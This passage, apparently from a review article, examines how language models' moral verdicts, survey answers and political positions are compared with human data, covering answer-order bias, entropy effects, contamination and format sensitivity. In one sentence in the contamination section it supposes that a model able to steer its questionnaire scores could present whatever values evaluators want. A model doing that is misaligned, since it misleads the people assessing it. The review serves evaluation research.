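| o1 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
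| o3-mini | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.38 | 0.33 |

The models did well where people agreed. On the dilemmas that divided people most evenly, the gap rose to about 0.34 for the OpenAI models and 0.30 for the mixed panel, because even the best models often gave the same verdict, usually "acceptable", nearly every time. Giving the models an age and gender to imitate didn't help.

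Some of this gap is sampling noise. The formula from Arabi and colleagues for a perfect imitator's expected distance allows for noise only in the model's answers. Here the human shares are just as noisy, which makes the expected gap $\sqrt{2}$ times larger. With 32 judgements from each side, a perfect imitator's expected gap is 0.10 when human opinion is evenly split and 0.06 when it is split 90–10. The models' gap of 0.34 is therefore much too large to be chance, but it should be compared with 0.10 rather than zero.

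The overall averages are less impressive than they look. The dataset has almost exactly the same number of dilemmas at each of five levels of consensus, from 50–60% to 90–100%, so the majority's share averages about 75%. A respondent who called every act acceptable exactly half the time would have an average gap of about 0.25, as good as GPT-4o-mini's. So would a respondent who always sided with the majority. The models' errors look more like those of the second respondent, since they are small on dilemmas where people agree and large where people are divided.

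Russo and colleagues also compared the reasons that models and people gave. They used an automatic classifier to extract the values in each explanation, then grouped these into 60 categories. The ten most common values made up 81.6% of those in the models' explanations, but only 35.2% of those in people's. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' values and 5.5% of people's. Nine of the top ten were the same on both lists, so the models mostly used common human reasons, but used them more often than people did. Part of this difference may come from the writing task, because the models had to give a concise explanation, while the commenters could write what they liked.

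To broaden the models' answers, the researchers drew sets of values from the human explanations on each topic and told the models to judge by them. The average gap fell from 0.22 to 0.08, and on the most divided dilemmas from 0.31 to 0.05. The 0.05 figure is suspiciously low. A perfect imitator giving 32 independent answers would have a gap twice as large, or about 0.08 after allowing for the fact that the researchers sorted the dilemmas by the same human verdicts they used for scoring. The value profiles also came from the explanations of the people whose verdicts the models had to match, so the method wasn't tested on new people.

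### Whose verdicts these are

The forum has over 22 million subscribers, but the judgements come from people who chose to comment on a particular post. Russo and colleagues acknowledge that such people are more expressive and more comfortable discussing private matters in public than most. Commenters can also read others' comments before giving their own verdict, so 32 comments aren't 32 independent opinions.

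The researchers kept only the two verdicts that clear or blame the person asking. They dropped the forum's other three: everyone is in the wrong, nobody is, or the post leaves out something important. They state that the two they kept make up 98.6% of verdicts, but also give their shares as 63% and 27%, which add up to 90%. Whichever total is right, the dataset omits the verdicts of commenters who rejected the choice between clearing and blaming the person.

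The forum's posts may be in the models' training data, so Russo and colleagues tried to prevent the models from recognising them. They started with 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024, had GPT-4o-mini retell each one in more general terms, and then asked it three times whether the result came from the forum. They kept the 7.2% of posts that it never recognised, which may well describe unusual conflicts. The commenters also judged the full original posts, while the models judged summaries. If a summary omits the detail that annoyed people, a model could reasonably be more lenient.

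*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses 2,939 newer posts to reduce the same risk. The posts date from January to March 2025, a period that many models' publicly documented training data does not cover.

### The Moral Machine

The best-known moral-choice data come from a website where visitors decide whether a self-driving car with failed brakes should stay on course or swerve, knowing that somebody will die either way. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million such decisions from 233 countries and territories.

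Each accident varies several of nine factors at once: whether the victims are humans or pets, many or few, young or old, male or female, fit or unfit, of high or low status, passengers or pedestrians, and crossing legally or illegally, and whether the car has to swerve. This is a conjoint design, in which researchers vary many features at random and then estimate how much each one mattered.

The average marginal component effect is the answer for one feature. For age it is

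$$P(\text{spared}\mid\text{young})-P(\text{spared}\mid\text{old})$$

Suppose visitors judge 1,000 accidents in which they can spare either young people or old people, and they spare the young in 745 and the old in 255. The effect of age is 0.745 − 0.255 = 0.49, which is the actual figure. Other features, such as which group is crossing illegally, also vary between accidents. The website assigns them at random, so they favour each side about equally often and cancel out. An effect of 0 means that a feature made no difference on average, and an effect of 1 means that it always determined the choice.

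An effect does not show how answers are distributed across visitors. An effect of 0.49 could mean that three-quarters of visitors always spare the young, or that every visitor spares the young in three accidents out of four.

The sample is large enough to make the statistical error tiny (0.0008 for age), but the visitors selected themselves, and a larger sample doesn't correct for this. If people who enjoy online moral puzzles are unusually willing to trade lives against each other, 40 million decisions will be as biased as 40,000 would. Participation also varied widely by country, from 101 to 448,125 respondents among the 130 countries with at least 100, so a worldwide average mainly reflects the places where the website was popular.

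### Language models as Moral Machine respondents

Takemoto (2023), in *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, turned the accidents into text and gave up to 50,000 of them to each of four models. To compare a model with people, he calculated its nine effects $m_k$ and their distance from the human effects $h_k$:

$$d=\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{9}(m_k-h_k)^2}$$

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came closest to people's choices, and PaLM 2 was furthest from them. PaLM 2 was slightly inclined to save the smaller group, but when Takemoto asked why, it often explained that fewer people would die, so it had apparently miscounted. An effect can therefore result from misreading the question rather than from a moral preference.

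Ahmad and Takemoto (2024), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, extended the test to 52 models. Many leaned the same way as people, but far more strongly. These are approximate effects for GPT-4:

| Preference for sparing | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.6 | over 0.9 |
| More people over fewer | 0.6 | over 0.9 |
| Those crossing legally | 0.3 | 0.6 |
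| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Women over men | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Fit people over unfit people | 0.2 | −0.1 |

People spare humans over pets with an effect of 0.6, which means they do so in about 80% of accidents. GPT-4 did so in more than 95%. Its distance from people on these six factors is about 0.8, while a respondent who chose at random would have an effect of 0 on every factor and a distance of 0.93. GPT-4 is only a little closer to people than random choice because its preferences differ in strength, even though they have the same direction on five of the six factors. This fits SimBench's finding that the best model overall did worse than the uniform baseline on dilemmas of this kind.

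Newer model versions did not reliably move closer to human preferences. An early version of Gemini 1.5 Flash strongly favoured passengers (−0.7), and a later version favoured pedestrians just as strongly (0.7). People were nearly indifferent (0.1). Claude 3 Opus spared low-status and unfit characters more often than high-status and fit ones, whereas people did the opposite.

Model size has a more regular effect. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) tested 75 models and settings with between 0.27 billion and about 1 trillion parameters, though the figures for commercial models are estimates. The distance between models' and people's judgments was roughly proportional to the number of parameters to the power of −0.10, so it is about 21% smaller for a model ten times larger ($10^{-0.10}\approx 0.79$). Models that reasoned before answering were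 also closer to people, especially among small models. Takemoto found no effect of release date after controlling for size, although nearly all the models appeared in 2024 or 2025.

Takemoto calls this a scaling law for moral judgement. It may partly reflect reading comprehension, since a small model that loses track of who is standing where will answer more or less at random. Model size also explains only half of the variation in distance.

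### Different prompts and languages

Vida, Damken and Lauscher (2024), in *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences*, used the Moral Machine website's translations to test models in ten languages. No model reproduced the differences that Awad and colleagues had found between Western, Eastern and Southern groups of countries. The models' answers varied by language, but not in the way that answers from speakers of those languages do.

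Three small models answered at random in every language. Their root-mean-square error against people over the nine effects was between 0.32 and 0.34. That was nearly as good as the best model, Gemini 1.0 Pro (0.30), and better than GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B (both between 0.36 and 0.40). The random models' low errors don't reflect values similar to people's, so Vida and colleagues also report the average size of each model's effects, which is close to zero for a model that answers at random.

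Llama 3 70B was the worst match, with an error of 0.67. It preferred to spare pets over humans and fewer people over more. Yet in Ahmad and Takemoto's experiments, its preference for humans over pets was close to people's. GPT-3.5's choices also differed between studies, saving more people in Takemoto's first study and fewer in this one.

Vida and colleagues suspect that differences in the instructions explain the conflicting results. Takemoto asked which case was "better for autonomous driving", while they told the model that it was a self-driving car and had to choose scenario 1 or 2. Another possible explanation is that a model mistakenly gave the number of the group to save when the number stood for the group that would die, which would make its preferences appear reversed. Nobody has tested either explanation on these data, but a measure whose results can flip from saving people to saving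 pets is a weak basis for claims about a model's values.

### Who should get the kidney

Controlled experiments have far fewer participants than the Moral Machine, but they let researchers give people and models the same choices in the same format. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) repeats three earlier studies with models such as GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. In those studies, people decided which of two patients should receive the only available kidney.

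One study had people and models choose between patients who differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependants. Each model made the same 14 choices 60 times. People chose the less popular patient in 17.3% of their answers. For the models in the comparison, the figure ranged from 0.2% (Llama 3.3 70B) to 6.2% (Claude 3.5 Haiku). The models usually agreed with the human majority when the patients differed only in age or drinking. They agreed less consistently when the number of dependants differed, and Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured patients with fewer dependants.

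Larger differences appeared when considerations conflicted. In one study, 289 people generally treated age as more important than drinking, but could still choose an older patient over a younger one who drank heavily and had had cancer. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, regardless of other factors. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker. A third study used cases on which people are known to disagree, and most models often sided with the minority. The models gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add, and less to how long a patient had been waiting.

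Dickerson and colleagues then added the option of flipping a coin. People used it throughout the set of choices, but the models hardly ever did. Of the models, Claude 3.5 Haiku used it most, though still much less often than people. Replacing the coin with "both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models. This is stronger evidence that models are overconfident than anything in MoralChoice, because people faced the same choices and could also flip a coin.

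One objection is that 60 answers from one model shouldn't be expected to vary as much as answers from many different people. Dickerson and colleagues reply that hospitals and patients would consult a single system repeatedly, so its answers over many consultations are what matter. That is a good reason to care about the result, but repeated answers from one model still aren't equivalent to answers from a population.

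The researchers fine-tuned four open models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people and tested them on 1,320 further decisions by the same people. The best model, Qwen-3-14B, improved from 58% to 77% correct without the coin option, and from 45% to 66% with it. A decision tree, a simple statistical method with no information about kidneys or morality beyond these data, got 78% and 64%, respectively.

After training, the models did flip coins, but over 60% of their flips fell on choices where the person had decided, and they missed over 75% of people's flips. Dickerson and colleagues conclude that the models hadn't learned when indecision is appropriate, but these figures are weak evidence for that. If people flipped a coin at random on 20% of choices, and a model independently did the same, their rates would match exactly, but 80% of the model's flips would fall on choices where the person had decided,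 and it would miss 80% of people's flips. A better test would compare how often people and models flip the coin for each pair of patients.

The human samples are small, and Dickerson and colleagues note that they come mainly from Western, educated and wealthy societies. People elsewhere may well have different views on whether a drinker deserves a kidney.

### When people may decline to choose

Offering a third option can change the human answers used for comparison even more than it changes the models' answers. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how self-driving cars should treat different groups. They recruited participants to match each country's mix of ages, genders and ethnic groups, though older people remained somewhat under-represented. This is the most representative sample among the moral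 datasets described here.

Half of the participants had to choose which group to save, as on the Moral Machine website, and 87.7% of them would save women over men. The other half could also choose to treat the two groups equally, and 97.9% did. A follow-up study reworded the third option so that the car would still decide whom to kill but would ignore personal features. Large majorities again wanted it to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%), but 53.1% wanted it to spare people who were obeying the law.

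Bigman and Gray argue that the Moral Machine finds preferences for inequality because it gives visitors no way to express a preference for equality. Awad and colleagues' results still describe what people do when they have to choose. But a model that prefers equality, as nearly everyone in Bigman and Gray's second group did, cannot show it in the Moral Machine. Takemoto's first study excluded as invalid any answer that did not clearly pick one case. A reply such as "the car should not consider gender" would have been excluded along with the refusals.

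The size of a preference also depends on what else varies in the question. When gender is the only difference, a forced choice of 87.7% to 12.3% corresponds to an effect of 0.75. On the Moral Machine, where the number of people, their ages and the traffic lights also vary, the effect is about 0.1. GPT-4's effect of 0.4 is exaggerated relative to the second human figure but not the first. The second is the right comparison, because it and GPT-4's figure both come from accidents in which several factors vary at once.

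Bigman and Gray did not test language models, but their questions, including the third option, would be easy to give to one. Researchers could then compare its answers with those of a roughly representative sample of people who were asked the same questions in the same words. MoralChoice, the forum data and the Moral Machine do not allow this comparison.

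## Scores produced by answer format or by near-even opinion

A score comparing a model's answers with people's can be misleading even when both were asked the same question in the same words. The model may pick an option because of its letter or its place in the list. A group may also seem close to the model only because its members are split about as evenly as random guesses would be.

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) tests for both problems. The researchers used 25 multiple-choice questions from the 2019 American Community Survey, in which the US Census Bureau asks about matters such as sex, health insurance and income. They compared the answers of about 3.2 million people with those of 43 models, ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4. As in OpinionQA, they measured the probabilities each model assigned to the option letters.

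Questions about sex and income are useful even though a model has neither, because people's answers split much more evenly on some questions than on others. The population divides almost equally on sex, for example, while most people answer "no" when asked if they have given birth in the past year. The base models' answers hardly reflected such differences. How evenly a base model spread its answers depended mainly on its size, with larger models spreading them more evenly whatever the question.

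### Bias towards the option labelled "A"

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues put the answers in every possible order and measured how often a model chose the one labelled "A". With $k$ options, a model that ignores the labels chooses "A" with an average probability of $1/k$, and anything above that is A-bias. All the models had a substantial A-bias. It was strongest in those with up to a few billion parameters, which often gave "A" nearly all the probability. Tuned models were about as biased as base models.

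In a further test on base models, the researchers shuffled the letters and the positions separately. The letter mattered more often than the position. They suspected that models favour "A" because it often begins English sentences, so they replaced the label "B" with "I", an even more common first word. Small models then preferred "I". Using labels that are about equally common, such as R, S and N, somewhat reduced letter bias but increased position bias.

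Later studies confirm that the order matters, but their results differ on which option benefits. Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, put 62 World Values Survey questions to nine tuned models, 25 times in each format. Every model chose the same answer more often when it came last than when it came first, by between 5% and a factor of about 20. Each answer kept its number when it moved, so the labels can't explain this. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave identical distributions in both orders on 69% of the questions, and the smallest Llama model did so on none.

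Williams and colleagues also found that phi-3 favoured later options. Reversing the response scale moved its average answers by about 0.20, on a range from 0 to 1. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, concludes that the size of this position bias is well established but its direction is disputed. Telling a model that the options are in random order, or letting it reason first, doesn't remove the bias.

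The standard correction is to average a model's answers over many orderings of the answer options. Suppose a model gives "A" 80% of the probability whatever "A" stands for. Its answers seem to describe a population that is 80% male when "A" is "male" and 80% female when "A" is "female", so averaging the two gives 50–50.

After this correction, the base models' answers to the census questions were almost perfectly uniform, regardless of the question or the model's size. A model that always picks "A" also comes out uniform, so, as with MoralChoice, an even average doesn't mean that the model was undecided each time.

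The tuned models' corrected answers varied more between questions but were not consistently closer to the census. GPT-4 did best, but its answers were closer to the census than to a uniform distribution on only 6 of the 25 questions.

That figure depends partly on the choice of distance. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used Kullback–Leibler divergence, which heavily penalizes a model for giving probability to answers that people rarely choose. Suppose 99% of people answer "no" and a model answers "no" 80% of the time. The model is closer to uniform than to people by Kullback–Leibler divergence (0.28 bits against 0.62), but closer to people by total variation distance (0.19 against 0.30). The count of 6 may therefore make GPT-4 look slightly less similar to people than it is. But the researchers also tested openly available models on the questions in OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, using those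 datasets' own measures, and every model was closer to the uniform baseline than to any demographic group or country.

### Why an even model resembles a divided group

If a model gives every option the same probability, its distance from a group depends only on how evenly the group is divided. For a group with answer distribution $P$, the uniform distribution $U$ and $k$ options, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is

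$$D(P\,\|\,U)=\log_2 k-H(P)$$

where $H(P)$ is the entropy of the group's answers. Nothing in the formula depends on how the developers trained the model, so ranking groups by their closeness to such a model only ranks them by entropy. On a yes–no question, a group that splits 55–45 has an alignment score of 0.95 with a uniform model, and a group that splits 80–20 has a score of 0.70. The first group would score higher even if members of the second had written every word of the training data.

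The entropy of each group's answers explains several of OpinionQA's findings without any assumptions about the training data. Base models were closest to people with low incomes, moderates, and Protestants or Catholics. According to Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, these are the income, ideological and religious groups whose answers are closest to uniform. People aged 65 or over and widowed people, whom all the models represented poorly, are the furthest from uniform among the age and marital groups. Santurkar and colleagues had instead suggested that the base models imitate similar pools of internet writers, and that few older people rate models' answers.

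Spreading answers evenly across the options may also explain why the small model ada had the highest score with every ideological and income group, between 0.79 and 0.83. The uniform baseline that Suh and colleagues calculated for OpinionQA's 500 contentious questions corresponds to an alignment score of about 0.82. The question sets differ, so the similarity is only weak evidence. The census study also counts against this explanation, because before correction its small models tended to concentrate on "A" instead of spreading their answers. Scoring a uniform respondent on the same questions as ada would show how far ada's scores differ from those that evenly spread answers would produce.

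Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with the options in different orders, and their results held. However, this doesn't rule out the entropy explanation, because a model that splits its answers almost evenly among the options resembles the same divided groups in any order.

The case that answer format or near-even opinion produces the scores is weaker for tuned models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that order and label bias could have produced the shift of OpenAI's tuned models towards liberal and wealthy people, but they didn't test OpenAI's models on these questions because of the cost. Three tuned Llama models did not follow the entropy pattern before correction. In experiments by Graham and colleagues, the partisan gap in GPT-4.1's scores narrowed after right-leaning economics training and widened after left-leaning training. Entropy can't explain these changes,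 because the Democrats' and Republicans' answers stayed the same.

### The opposite bias in models that give one answer

Many newer tuned models put nearly all their probability on one option, which reverses the bias. A model that always answers "yes" has an alignment score of 0.55 with a group that splits 55–45 in favour, but 0.80 with one that splits 80–20. Such models seem closer to the more united group, as long as they pick that group's majority answer.

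In several studies, results depended on how evenly people were divided. In *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025), GPT-3.5 Turbo answered as members of various demographic groups. The more evenly people were divided on a question, the more groups it failed to match, and on the most divisive questions it failed to match nearly all of them. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compares models' advice with people's choices between two actions. Where people were most divided, the gap for many models was close to 50 percentage points, the largest possible when people are evenly split. In Hu and colleagues' comparison of base and tuned models, the tuned models lost their advantage once the entropy of human answers reached about 80% of its maximum.

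This matters for the Western lean that Wightman and colleagues found in current models, because they compared each model's most frequent answer with the answers of individual Europeans. Suppose a model answers 3 on a five-point scale. In one country everybody answers 3, and in another half the people answer 1 and half answer 5. Both countries have the same average, but the model's agreement score is 1 with the first and 0.6 with the second. Some of Sweden's lead over Bulgaria could therefore come from Swedes agreeing more with one another. The ten models had similar patterns of closeness to the groups, which could be because they have similar values or because the groups' own answers largely determined the scores.

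### How Mongolia came second

The original bias, towards evenly divided groups, can return when models state percentages, because those percentages tend to be flatter than people's answers. Liu and colleagues compared the percentages from OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model, with the answers of 66 countries and regions in the World Values Survey. The prompt named no country. Mongolia came second, although the model had seen virtually no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers are nearly even, so a uniform respondent matches them well too:

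| Country | Uniform respondent | OLMo-3.1-32B | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.800 | 0.892 | 0.905 | 0.906 |
| Mongolia | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.879 | 0.875 |
| Myanmar | 0.750 | 0.767 | 0.783 | 0.772 |

A fairer comparison measures how much of the gap between the uniform respondent's score and a perfect score each model closes. For the United States, OLMo closes 46% of the gap, and Qwen and Llama each close about 53%. For Mongolia, OLMo closes 18%, Qwen 12% and Llama 9%. Qwen and Llama do no better on Mongolia than on Myanmar (13% and 9%), which is near the bottom of the original ranking.

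Liu and colleagues correct the ranking differently, by mixing the stated percentages with the probabilities of the option letters. This moves Mongolia from second to tenth place for OLMo and lowers it by an average of 11 places across six models. Even before this correction, Mongolia did not rank high for every model, and was only 26th for GPT-4.1. Their method depends on weights fitted to other surveys, whereas calculating the uniform respondent's score requires only the human answers.

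### Stability, extrapolation and steering

There are reasons to doubt a country score besides order and entropy. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested three assumptions behind claims that a model shares a culture's values: that trivial changes of format don't alter the result, that agreement on some topics predicts agreement on others, and that a prompt can make a model answer like people from a given culture. They tested five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B.

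One stability test used 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA and either reversed the scale or asked for the text of an option instead of its number. The models' answers often shifted by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the comparison. A change of format can therefore shift a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

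Khan and colleagues also tested choices that don't mention values. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and the models rated the applicants. Asking for reasons before the rating significantly changed the models' preferences on three of six cultural dimensions. So did changing the model's role between hiring manager, job applicant and career coach.

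The test of extrapolation used a questionnaire by the psychologist Geert Hofstede, which scores countries on the same six dimensions. The researchers clustered 65 countries by the scores from the models' answers. Clusters based on one or two dimensions had little in common with those based on all six. The same was true of the countries' real scores, so this is a reason to distrust any conclusion about a culture drawn from a few topics, whether it concerns models or people. Each model also answered for a different set of 13 countries, so differences between models could have affected the clusters.

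Steering the models to answer as people from particular countries worked badly. Their answers were on average 6.1 times as far from the human answers as the countries' answers were from one another. An optimized prompt with examples reduced the ratio to 1.9. The comparison is harsh, however, because each model had to choose particular options, while GlobalOpinionQA contains only country-level results. When a country is divided on a question, the answers of individual citizens are also far from the country's average.

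Mazeika and colleagues had concluded that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues also found such a hierarchy when GPT-4o had to favour one of two countries. When they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it for every pair of countries, much as people in Bigman and Gray's study chose equal treatment once they could. The hierarchy therefore depends on a question that rules out equality, though GPT-4o may still be biased and have simply learned that neutrality is the acceptable answer.

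### One answer for every country

A model can also seem to understand a country because it gives roughly the same answers for every country. Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, asked five American and five Chinese models to answer Hofstede's questionnaire as an average person from each of 20 countries, in 20 languages. The models' scores for the countries clustered near the middle of nearly every dimension, while the countries' real scores were much further apart.

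By plain distance, the models matched India best. Sukiennik and colleagues call this incidental, because India happens to be close to the global average. They therefore propose a deviation ratio:

$$\text{Deviation ratio}=\frac{\text{country's distance from the global average}}{\text{model's distance from the country}}$$

A model that gives the global average for every country always has a ratio of 1, because its distance from each country equals that country's own distance from the average. The ratio was 1.99 for the United States, 1.13 for Germany and 1.02 for India, and it was below 1 for 15 of the 20 countries. For those 15, repeating the global average would have been more accurate than the models' attempts to imitate each country's people.

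This result is more damaging than the paper's phrase "moderate cultural middle ground" suggests. It may not apply to newer models, because the ten models included GPT-3.5 and none newer than GPT-4o and its contemporaries.

### Recall of published answers

Survey results and psychological questionnaires are widely available online, so a model may score well by recalling them. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that this could affect their own test, because they compared GPT-4o-mini, whose training data runs to October 2023, with a survey from 2022. They think it unlikely that the training data included results for each demographic group, but they can't rule it out.

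Recall of published results could also contribute to some of the best recent scores. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), models stated answer percentages for the General Social Survey, whose results have been public for decades. Their percentages had a Jensen–Shannon divergence of only 0.011 to 0.023 from the real answers, so the models were not giving uniform answers. But they predicted individuals' answers no better than simple statistical baselines did. A model that had memorized the published totals would be expected to show this pattern, although one with good general knowledge of Americans might too.

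*Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) directly tested whether models had memorized psychological questionnaires. It gave 21 models statements from four well-known inventories, including Schwartz's 40-item values questionnaire, with the most important word missing. The models supplied the exact word 39% of the time on average, and GPT-5 did so 79% of the time. Some words are easy to guess from the rest of the sentence, so not all of this is memory.

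The models could also tell which trait or value a statement measures (0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect). This is weaker evidence of memorization, because anyone who understands "I am talkative" can see that it concerns extraversion. When the researchers asked for answers that would produce a low, medium or high score, GPT-5 missed the target by 0.10 points on average, while random answers would miss by about 2. A model with this ability could present whatever values its developers or users seem to want, though the experiment doesn't show that models do this without being asked.

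Remembering a poll is a legitimate way for a model to know about Americans, so recall is not a problem when a benchmark tests that knowledge. But a high score on old questions may be weak evidence that the model can predict answers to a new one.

### Checks that answer these objections

Shuffling the options deals with most order and label bias. *GYROval* notes that it is the only workable remedy for models that return just text, since other corrections need token probabilities. On rating scales, a full shuffle destroys the order from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", so researchers usually reverse the scale instead. Williams and colleagues did this for half of their samples, and *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), a comparison of people's and models' ratings of short scenarios, uses both directions. Reversal leaves the middle option in the same position, so it does not correct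 a tendency to choose that option.

Researchers should vary the wording as well. *The Generation Gap* (2024) found that eight prompts produced inconsistent answers to 56.3% of World Values Survey questions. The disagreements were often small, and on 95.5% of questions most answers fell on the same option or the ones next to it. Averaging over the prompts is reasonable in such cases. It is also practical, since eight wordings and two directions of the scale require about 24,000 prompts for all of OpinionQA. Using all 24 orders of four options instead of two directions would raise that to about 288,000.

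Every table of scores should include a uniform respondent's score, preferably calculated separately for each group or country. A study that varies the situation or the group also needs a second baseline that always gives the overall human distribution. *Beyond Averages* (2026) used one in a test of consumer choices. The models reproduced the broad differences between conditions fairly well, but none predicted how many items people would buy better than the baseline, which ignored the condition.

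Researchers can control for a group's entropy by calculating how much of the gap between the uniform respondent's score and a perfect score a model closes, as in the Mongolian example, or by comparing groups whose answers are divided to the same degree. Neither method is enough for models that nearly always give one answer, because they score better against groups whose members agree, so a majority baseline is the more relevant comparison for these models. Khan and colleagues also recommend that researchers register their methods before seeing the results and try to overturn their own conclusions by changing the test.

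Researchers can rule out recall only by testing models on unpublished answers. They can run a new poll and question the models before releasing the results, or use questions the models can't have seen. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) tested models on unseen questions in Mandarin. The best model predicted 52% of people's answers exactly. Always choosing the most common answer predicted 47%, and a conventional statistical model trained on the same population predicted 58%.

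## Whether questionnaire answers predict what models say and do in use

People seldom ask chatbots multiple-choice questions about values. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) found that only 92 of 10,000 opening requests (0.9%) from *WildChat*, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models, asked for advice. But other requests involve values too, since writing an essay on gun control or a difficult email to a colleague involves choosing what to emphasise. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) found that 44% of a sample of conversations with Anthropic's Claude called for interpretation more than for facts. The practical importance of a gap between a model's survey answers and the public's depends on whether the model's answers carry over to conversations like these.

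### Forced choices and free replies

The best-known test of whether questionnaire answers predict what models say in use is based on the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 statements such as "all authority should be questioned". Respondents choose one of four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option, and the test places them on an economic and a social scale. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found 12 papers that had given the test to language models. Ten of them used prompts designed to force a choice.

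The researchers first gave ten models the statements and options without requiring them to choose one. The most compliant, a version of Mistral 7B, gave a valid answer to 76% of the statements, while three of the four versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave none. In a sample of 100 invalid replies, 95 stressed that the model couldn't express an opinion and 63 argued both sides, but only 6 were refusals. Adding pressure, such as "or I will lose my job", affected the models differently. One version of GPT-3.5 complied more often, the Llama 2 models stopped answering, and GPT-4 rarely complied with any of the prompts.

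The researchers then tried ten wordings of the question, such as asking for the model's "view" instead of its "opinion", on GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, the two models that complied most often. Both models were always left-wing and libertarian, but their positions moved by about 3 points on scales from −10 to 10, more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's 2020 chart.

Finally, the two models wrote free text about each statement, such as a blog post or an opinion piece. The prompts still told them to take a clear stance. GPT-4 then labeled each text as agreeing or disagreeing with the statement, and its labels matched those of human annotators almost exactly.

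| Number of statements, out of 62 | GPT-3.5 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice: both agreed and disagreed, depending on the wording | 23 | 14 |
| Free text: both agreed and disagreed, depending on the wording | 13 | 10 |
| Mostly agreed in multiple choice, mostly disagreed in free text | 19 | 23 |
| Mostly disagreed in multiple choice, mostly agreed in free text | 0 | 0 |

On about a third of the statements, the questionnaire answer was the opposite of the position in the blog post. All the reversals went from agreement in the questionnaire to disagreement in the blog post, so the format probably explains some of them. A model may tend to accept a statement when it picks from a list and argue against it when it writes an essay. Röttger and colleagues also report that the free replies were more right-wing and more libertarian, but a general tendency to disagree could produce such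 a shift, given how the test words its statements.

Free-text answers were somewhat more stable than multiple-choice answers, but they didn't show a fixed set of opinions either. The researchers therefore recommend narrow claims that someone can check, such as "this model usually opposes the death penalty in blog posts", rather than broad ones such as "this model is left-wing", which cover many situations that nobody has tested.

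### The first token and the written answer

Log-probability distributions have a related problem, because the most probable option letter may not match the answer the model writes. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared the two on 414 OpinionQA questions about public issues, using six tuned models and ten orders of the options. For Llama 2 7B, the first token and the written answer differed in as many as 66% of cases, compared with 13% for the 70B version.

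Refusals caused much of the mismatch. Llama 2 7B refused to answer about half the questions in writing, whereas Santurkar and colleagues, using token probabilities, had reported refusal rates as low as 1–2% for other tuned models. But first-token and written answers also differed when the model did answer. The first-token method recorded C about 85% of the time for Llama 2 70B when the prompt included a made-up example that ended in "Answer: C", and 32% of the time when the prompt had a plain instruction to start with a letter.

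The written answers of five of the six models also changed less than their first-token answers when the options were reordered. Refusals may exaggerate this advantage, since a model that refuses a question in all ten orders counts as perfectly consistent. A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), also found written answers more robust, except in a Mistral model whose first tokens usually matched its text.

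This comparison requires token probabilities, so researchers can't repeat it on many newer models. According to *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning about fables, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 don't supply them. Where probabilities are available, researchers can easily check whether the first token can substitute for the full reply by reading a sample of replies.

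### Political writing for users

The models in these two studies are long out of date, and few researchers have closely repeated the work on current models, but some have begun to include the comparison in new studies. For each politician's social media post, *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) asks a model five direct questions about its stance and also has it write a reply and a comment. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) presents political items as both multiple-choice and open questions, partly because models may tend to agree with whatever statement they are given.

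The largest test of realistic requests is *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025), which combines 3,916 writing requests from real conversations, such as "write a blog about", with 212 political issues. The researchers tested eight models from 2024, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, on 1,000 of these requests per issue. Llama 3.1 70B also classified every model's texts, including its own, on a five-point scale from entirely in favour to entirely against.

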